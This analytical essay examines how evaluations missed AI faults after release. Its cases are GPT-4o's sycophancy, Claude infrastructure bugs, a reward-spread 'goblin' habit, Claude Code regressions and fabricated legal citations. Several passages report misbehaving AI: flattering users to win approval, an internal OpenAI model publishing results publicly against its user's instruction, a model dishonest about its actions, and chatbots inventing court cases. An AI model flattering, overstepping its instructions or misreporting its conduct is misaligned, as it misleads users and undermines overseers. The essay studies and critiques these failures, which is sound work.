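The training rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, the developer would see higher approval in the test and take it for an improvement. In the invented example, if the new signals' scores are the shares of users who approve, switching from candid to flattering replies raises approval from 50% to 90%. A larger trial would estimate the 90% more precisely but still not reveal the fault.

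The test could still have caught a model that was slow, rude or bad at following instructions, because users dislike those things, but it could not detect a fault that users like.

Return visits are recorded without users clicking a button, but people may also come back for the flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who had used a sycophantic model were more likely to say they would return to it. In its first account, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change works only if people eventually tire of flattery or notice that it has harmed them.

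Averages can also hide a minority's strong dislike. If 70 of 100 users slightly prefer a new version and the other 30 strongly dislike it, the new version clearly wins a side-by-side comparison. After release, the 30 can post their objections, and other people can see what they are objecting to. Something like this may have happened with HH, which the A/B testers liked and OpenAI's most vocal users hated.

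A developer can make an A/B test more independent by changing what it measures. The developer can have a separate grader score a random sample of replies for sycophancy, instead of asking whether users liked them. OpenAI did this with its next major model.

### A missing test or an overruled warning

OpenAI's specification named sycophancy as a fault, but the company had no release test for it and admitted that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch it. One could conclude that the evaluation failed and that the remedy is a better test.

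One could also conclude that the evaluation worked and the company ignored it. OpenAI said it had to decide before the launch whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the other results were good. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts.

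The strength of the warning depends on how often the testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and the testers always sense it. If they also feel uneasy about half of the sound updates, a warning means an 18% chance of a serious fault. If they feel uneasy about only a tenth of the sound ones, the chance is 53%. OpenAI has not published any record of its testers' false alarms, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. But with hundreds of millions of users, even an 18% chance looks like a good reason to wait a week and investigate.

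The good A/B result should hardly have reduced that concern, because a sycophantic model would do at least as well in such a test as a sound one. The good offline scores were no evidence against sycophancy either, because none of the offline tests measured it. OpenAI weighed these two positive results against one vague negative one, but only the negative one had much bearing on the fault.

For HH, then, the launch decision was the more direct failure, though the lack of a sycophancy test made it easier to get wrong. If a test had scored HH well above the previous version for sycophancy, the testers could have weighed that score against the other numbers. The case that evaluation failed is stronger for GG, because neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention any tester who objected to it before release.

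Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 Krueger had tested an earlier OpenAI model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Those results concerned a different model and a different fault, so they could not have shown that HH in particular was unsafe. They do weaken the excuse that emotional use of chatbots was a surprise. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it hadn't seen much use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier.

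### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The most important promise concerned the launch decision. OpenAI undertook to treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
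- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- measure more closely how well models follow the Model Spec
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The sycophancy test appeared within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing, reports results on a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real use and to prompt bad replies. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI then checked a random sample of the fast model's replies in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

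The agreement between the two measurements is encouraging. The fast model's offline score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the fall in real conversations, although a score and a rate are different kinds of quantity. The A/B figures are more useful than April's because they do not depend on users objecting to flattery, but they show only the relative change. If the starting rate were 10%, a 69% fall would leave about 3%, which would still be a great many replies. The comparison is also with the GPT-4o of summer 2025. OpenAI gives no score for HH, which would have helped test whether the new evaluation could have stopped the old mistake.

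OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. But a model trained against a grader may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects, which is a milder form of the problem with the thumbs signal. OpenAI doesn't state whether the same grader also scored the tests. If it did, the low scores are weaker evidence than they appear, and human readers who had no part in the training would be a better check.

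Later system cards focus on related problems. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirms that the standard checks before release now included tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania, but it gives no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also gives no sycophancy score, but it introduces tests in which a simulated user keeps up a long conversation and responds to what the model writes. These tests are better suited to a fault that can build up over many messages than tests of a single reply to a fixed script.

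The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) likewise cover emotional reliance but give no separate figure for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately. A good score for emotional reliance doesn't rule it out, because a model can flatter someone's essay or business plan without making that person dependent on it.

OpenAI has also published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, including personality and tone. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. These tests fulfil another of the promises, but each score covers the whole specification, so readers can't tell from it how much of the gain came from less flattery.

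It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to block releases. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced, with 94.5% of its replies acceptable in a deliberately difficult test, down from 98.6%. Early A/B measurements pointed the same way, but with low statistical confidence because bad replies were rare and the trial was small. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further. That was defensible, since the August version of GPT-5 had scored only 68.8%, but it shows that the company still has to decide how bad a result must be to stop a launch. By September 2026 it had a stricter rule for at least one stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month partly because the model was dishonest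 about its own actions, which is the sort of fault the 2025 promise was meant to cover.

Some critics doubted that better testing would be enough. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz blamed OpenAI's aims, accusing the company of "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025).

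Later events give Mowshowitz some support. GPT-5 was less flattering, and many users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in improving ChatGPT. A company can use such signals and still control for flattery, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-5, but OpenAI still had a commercial reason to favour agreeable models.

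OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company faced lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. To Vima reported that OpenAI withdrew the model on 13 February, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

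## Other faults that developers traced after release

Users recognised GPT-4o's flattery within about three days. In four later episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic, the faults were harder to recognise or explain. Each time, the developer published a postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers bugs in the system that runs its Claude models for users, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) concerns a tool for programmers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is about a model that only OpenAI's staff were using, so "release" in that case means limited internal use.

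| | Claude servers | Goblins | Claude Code | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | By November 2025 | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | No date published |
| First noticed | Early August 2025 | November 2025 | Early March 2026 | No date published |
| Cause found | By 12 September | After the release of GPT-5.4, around March 2026 | By 10 April (lost reasoning) and 20 April (word limit) | No date published |
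| Fixed | 28 August to 18 September | Partly in March; GPT-5.5 still had the habit in April | 7, 10 and 20 April | Before 20 July 2026 |
| Who noticed | Users | Users and staff | Users | OpenAI, during monitored staff use |
| Why tests missed it | Noisy scores; no continuous tests on live servers | Nobody was counting the words | Rare trigger; staff used a different version; too few evaluations | Tests covered shorter tasks |

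### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and Anthropic has to tune its software separately for each. This software decides which server handles a request and turns the model's calculations into words. All three bugs were in this software, not in the trained model, so testing the model on a correctly working machine would not have found them.

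On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began wrongly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers caused many more to be misdirected. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) that made no sense in context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

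The third bug affected how the software chose each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability. Anthropic's software keeps only the most likely ones, typically enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total, and picks one at random. Finding the most likely tokens exactly is slow when the calculation is spread over dozens of chips, so the software used a fast approximation that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could discard the most likely token.

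In December 2024, engineers had seen the most likely token disappear and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they found a cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation, so they corrected it and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximation, which now appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran just before it and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

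Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group. It admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also tends to recover from isolated mistakes, which keeps its final scores up.

An average score can easily hide a fault like the first one. Suppose, for illustration, that a request sent to the wrong server has a 60% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.16 points. Nobody would notice that drop, because two tests of 1,000 fresh questions each typically differ by about 1.8 points through chance alone. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the drop would be 3.2 points, which is large enough to raise suspicion but could still be due to chance.

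Some users could see the fault much more clearly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. In the invented example, those users would have lost the full 20 points. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

But their complaints were hard to interpret, because other users saw nothing wrong and the three bugs had different symptoms on different systems. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) observed at the time that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic received its first reports in early August and began investigating late in the month. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately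 connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

Anthropic caught part of the problem early. According to a notice that Willison quotes, the trouble with Opus 4.1, a larger model, lasted 56.5 hours and ended with a rollback on 28 August. Those dates match the bug that produced the stray characters, which kept affecting Sonnet 4 until 2 September. So Anthropic had apparently undone the bad change for Opus 4.1 while it was still harming Sonnet 4.

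Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the programmer Mike Hearn criticized an apparent lack of unit tests and complained that Anthropic's answer was simply to rely more on evaluations.

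I think Hearn has a point about the approximation. A program can compare the approximate result with the exact one thousands of times and report any mismatch, without the noise of a benchmark score. But it would have to run under many different conditions, because the bug was erratic. Anthropic switched to the exact method after finding that it was no longer much slower, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The routing bug is a better case for continuous evaluation, because it existed only in the live system.

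### How one personality's goblins spread

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, and the increases did not look especially alarming.

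After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures became much more common and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

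OpenAI then compared replies with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during training. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the replies with goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had meant to reward a playful style, and unintentionally rewarded the mentions of goblins that came with it.

That explained the mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses but not in others, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, although they started at a much lower rate without them.

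Developers also reuse a model's replies as examples for further training, which can amplify the effect of a reward. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's replies, some of those replies become training examples, and the next round of training makes goblins more common still. When OpenAI searched the training examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

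OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's staff noticed the fault as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. They released the model with the fault still in it, but added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

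The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The reward clearly favoured creature words, and the parallel rise would be expected if the habit had spread. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so it is unknown what share of the goblin mentions in ordinary responses the reward caused. OpenAI itself wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

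A model's habit of using the word "goblin" is unusually easy to trace because a computer can count the word. A developer could also compare how often the old and new versions use every common word, without guessing which one will cause trouble. That would not work for a habit with no fixed vocabulary, such as a slight readiness to excuse the user's mistakes. The same kind of reward could spread that habit just as well, and it would be much harder to find.

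### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a product in which a Claude model writes, edits and runs programs for its user. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the product that made it work worse for many people. The changes did not affect the model when other companies used it through Anthropic's programming interface.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the loss in intelligence acceptable. Users disagreed, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices that they could change the setting. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

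The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that Claude can look up why it made an edit. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. But from 26 March, the software also deleted it at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make strange tool choices. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some people complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly.

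The bug went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

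Anthropic then gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer to see whether a newer model would have caught the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that better models can find some faults before release that older models and people miss, but the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew was there. The company did not report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code, and a reviewer that flagged everything would have passed the same test. Opus 4.7 was also not publicly available until 16 April, six days after the fix.

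The third change, a length limit, came with that release. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After more complaints, engineers tried removing lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

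Anthropic does not give the size of that evaluation, its margin of error or the number of other evaluations in the set. If engineers run enough tests, one will show a 3% drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop. The explanation is also plausible, because Anthropic had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems.

Users were often right that something was wrong but less reliable about what it was. One outside analysis of Claude Code's logs found that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April, posting as bcherny, that a recent update hid the reasoning from users without reducing it, and that this had probably distorted the analysis. Cherny also wrote that Anthropic had carefully evaluated its change to the default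 effort. By then, the bug that did delete reasoning was 11 days old, and nobody at Anthropic had confirmed it.

After the server bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on live systems. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The new faults were in the product's code and instructions, so better server tests would not have helped much. This fits Wu's finding that checks based on past incidents are good at preventing repeats but poor at catching new faults.

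Anthropic's 2026 promises were more closely related to the new causes. The company said it would have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets, run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence.

### A model that worked for too long for its tests

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. When a limited number of staff used it under monitoring, it sometimes took unauthorised actions that the existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

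The model tended to keep pursuing a goal when it ran into a restriction, where earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user. In one case, its user had told it to share its results only inside the company, but it followed the rules of the benchmark it was working on, which called for public submissions, and published the results on a public website. OpenAI soon withdrew the material, but other participants had already used it in their own entries.

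The tests missed this behaviour partly because they were too short. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking an unacceptable action at each step. A 50-step test has a 0.5% chance of showing one, while a 10,000-step job has a 63% chance. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so the risk may well rise during a job and the true gap may be wider.

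OpenAI had also built many of its controls around single actions, which a system could allow, block or refer to the user. But a series of actions can have an unacceptable result even if each one looks harmless, so the company added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to hold on to its instructions for longer. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, the company had seen no serious circumvention.

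OpenAI gave no numbers for the replay, and it graded the severity itself. The replayed model didn't always attempt the same unwanted action, partly because its choices are random and partly because OpenAI could not rebuild the situations perfectly. The larger limitation is that the situations came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so the model could still misbehave in ways that neither the old tests nor the first period of use had revealed. OpenAI does not claim to have ruled this out. It argues that limited use, monitoring and the ability to pause are necessary because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

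Early use worked much like another test, with real tasks and few users. It was more informative than OpenAI's earlier tests because the tasks were as long as the ones the model would do in practice.

### Faults that set off no alarm

In the two Anthropic episodes, the company learned of the problem from user complaints. Bajaj tried to measure how common this is by collecting incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems, academic papers and the press. In 19 of 36 incidents (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people found the fault only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

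The 53% figure is weaker than it looks. Bajaj, the only author, chose the incidents and decided which ones counted as silent. A second person classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj every time, but nobody independently checked the silent label. The abstract describes 50 "real-world production incidents", but according to the body of the paper, 14 of them are composites that Bajaj made from anonymised patterns. The 53% excludes those 14. The paper presents the collection as failures of language models, but its sources include the inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system that dates from 1999.

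Five of the 19 silent incidents are silent by definition, because they belong to a category for failures of the evaluation itself. Excluding that category leaves 31 incidents, of which 14 (45%) are silent. Either way, a large share of the faults in the collection set off no alarm, but the percentage can't be applied to AI systems in general because courts and journalists mostly record serious cases.

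Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of blindness is more useful than the count. Blindness is incidental when every measurement a developer has set up looks normal during a failure, but the available signals allow another measurement that would look abnormal. It is structural when every measurement those signals allow would look normal. To fix structural blindness, a developer needs a new kind of information, such as a careful human judgement or an independent specification.

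Most of the faults in the four episodes look incidental. A search for Thai characters in English answers would have found the corrupted output, and counting how often words appeared did reveal the mentions of goblins. Before release, developers could have run the evaluation that exposed the problem with Claude Code's word limit. The long-running model needed longer tests, which are expensive but possible.

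Whether blindness is structural depends on what counts as an available signal. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a mistake in a formula in an open-source program for training language models. The training curves looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with another developer's published specification. But anyone could have made that comparison earlier, so the mistake was undetectable only from the curves. Similarly, the tests missed Claude Code's lost reasoning, but Opus 4.7 found it by reading the code. A developer that thinks its blindness is structural should probably first check which signals it has left out.

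### What developers leave out

Developers' own accounts are the best evidence of what caused these faults and in what order events happened. Only Anthropic could have known that its engineers had removed a workaround dating from the previous December, and only OpenAI could have compared rewards for replies with and without goblins. Outsiders had to guess. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 many Claude Code users suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied it, and its postmortem gives other reasons in convincing detail, but outsiders can't inspect the servers to confirm them.

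A company also decides how to describe its own conduct. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but in the same post it described deliberately lowering the default effort after tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence. Both statements can be true if changing a product's settings doesn't count as degrading the model, though many users would not care about the difference. Some told Fortune (2026) that they had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. InfoQ (2026) noted that users had also raised Claude Code's practice of handing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, which the postmortem did not address. That practice may have had nothing to do with the decline, but readers can't tell from Anthropic's account.

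The accounts are also not a fair sample of failures. The two Anthropic postmortems followed weeks of public complaints. OpenAI explained the goblins on 29 April 2026, a day after Willison (2026) quoted the instruction against mentioning them. The account of the long-running model is the exception, since few outsiders knew of the model's behaviour, although one incident took place on a public website. A company faces no public pressure to explain a fault that users never notice, and it can't write a postmortem about a fault that it hasn't noticed either.

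Readers therefore can't tell from these accounts how often such faults occur. If one company finds 40 serious faults in a year and another finds five, but each publishes two postmortems, readers see the same record for both. A third company that finds 40 and publishes nothing would look better than either.

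## Fabricated citations in court filings

When someone files a document that cites a case an AI system invented, the judge may describe the error in a public decision. AI companies choose which of their models' faults to explain publicly, but they don't control what judges write. There are now more than 2,000 such decisions, so fabricated citations are among the best-documented AI errors found in use.

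### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The case went to the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where Avianca asked the judge to dismiss it. According to the court's decision, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Mata's lawyers opposed the request with a document that cited and quoted judicial opinions that did not exist.

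Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had used ChatGPT for the research. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the document under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023 without meaningfully checking the cases. According to Midpage's summary of the decision, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find several of the cases. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. On 25 April LoDuca filed excerpts from the fake opinions.

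The order to produce the opinions was a good test because anyone can get a real opinion from a law library or a database. More text from the chatbot that had invented the opinions was not evidence that they existed.

The lawyers began to admit the truth on 25 May, after Judge P. Kevin Castel had ordered one of them to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. On 22 June Castel found that Schwartz and LoDuca had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also required them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author in the six fake opinions.

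In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". Ambrogi reports in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) that the lawyers might have escaped sanctions if they had told the truth soon after Avianca questioned the citations.

### Who could have stopped the fakes

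OpenAI had the first opportunity to catch the fault. Even in spring 2025 its hallucination tests could not block a release, so the release of a model with the fault does not mean the tests missed it. The company released models it knew could invent facts and left the checking to users.

Companies that sell AI research tools to lawyers promised greater reliability. Their tools search a collection of legal documents before answering, which should reduce fabrication. But Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures include answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech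 vendors* (2026) describes a review of these companies' marketing by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He found that most of the companies had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

Later evidence is less systematic, but the problem persists. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The court warned that such errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted providers, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. When Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check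 AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that the cases cited in such briefs are real, so these errors can look like ordinary legal writing.

The next check should come from whoever files the document. Lawyers are trained to look up cases and usually have the databases to do it, so a lawyer who files a fake citation has generally skipped an easy check. Many blame a lack of time, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). Being caught doesn't always stop them. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after someone had pointed out the problem. The lawyer told the court that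 90% of the citations were accurate, but this did not persuade the judges.

Liu and colleagues note that many people who represent themselves in court don't know AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases. These litigants often filed citations that no one had checked.

Someone who files a fabricated citation may not have opened a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in the High Court in England. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

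Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to check citations, because exposing a fake case discredits the other side. Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases within two weeks. In an Australian immigration case that Charlotin records from December 2025, the government told the court that several cited authorities did not exist, and the applicant's lawyer admitted that an AI program had generated the submissions.

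Judges and their clerks are the last check before a ruling, and they sometimes find fabricated citations themselves. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware discovered false authorities in a brief and fined two lawyers in November 2026, the year after they filed it.

Judges use AI too. More than 60% of US federal judges have done so at least once, according to Saxena (2026) in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. Charlotin lists a judge as the AI user in one case at the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, and counts four fabricated cases there. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* links to a report on an American judge whose ruling contained AI-generated errors and whose case was then reassigned. A fabricated citation is more dangerous in a ruling than in a brief, because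 both sides have finished arguing and the ruling takes effect. The losing side still has a reason to look up the cases, but it may have to appeal to change the result.

### Charlotin's database

Charlotin started the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody relied on AI-hallucinated material and discussed the matter in more than passing. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and describes these as a judgment call. Most entries concern fake cases, but the database also covers false quotations, misdescribed sources and outdated law.

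The database's total has grown quickly. It was 206 in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). A copy whose latest entry dates from 26 January 2026 lists 979, and by 4 June the total was 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States. Robert reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

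Vaquill downloaded the full data in October and counted the American entries by who was responsible. People representing themselves accounted for 885 entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), with one entry in both groups. About 20 involved only others, such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

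Only 117 of the database's 587 entries for lawyers name the AI tool involved. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. The database would therefore be of little help to a developer looking for faults in its own model.

Robert reports that the number of cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. In April, Charlotin had said the rate was still rising, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

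Some of the fall is probably due to late reporting. If Robert's quarters go by the date of the decision, the database now contains about 1,406 decisions from before April 2026. Charlotin counted "more than 1,200" on 3 April, so perhaps as many as 200 were added later. The latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. The third quarter has 86 fewer decisions than the first, and late additions could close that gap. The fourth quarter is unfinished, but it looks low even so, since 117 decisions in 54 days is a pace of about 200 a quarter. However, it has also had the least time for late additions.

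There is also a delay between filing and decision. The Delaware lawyers' brief was from the previous year, so a fine in November 2026 is weak evidence about the models available that month. An improvement or decline in models would take months to show up in the database.

### Why the database gives no rate

Each entry in the database is one decision, which may involve one fabricated citation or dozens. Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, an average of nearly two each. Some of the database's entries record the number of fabrications, but its headline total counts only decisions.

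One dispute can also produce several entries. A December 2025 copy of the list has two entries for what looks like the same Michigan appeal, *Groux v. CSL* and *Groulx v. CSL Limited*. One attributes the AI use to a self-represented litigant and the other to a lawyer. A few duplicates have little effect on a list of 2,000, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences in the counts.

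More seriously, Charlotin's total depends on what judges choose to write. In British Columbia, a tribunal noted that one party had cited cases that did not exist or did not apply, and declined to discuss them. Another tribunal could ignore such citations without mentioning them, and Charlotin would have nothing to record. In a bankruptcy appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a dissenting judge saw "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

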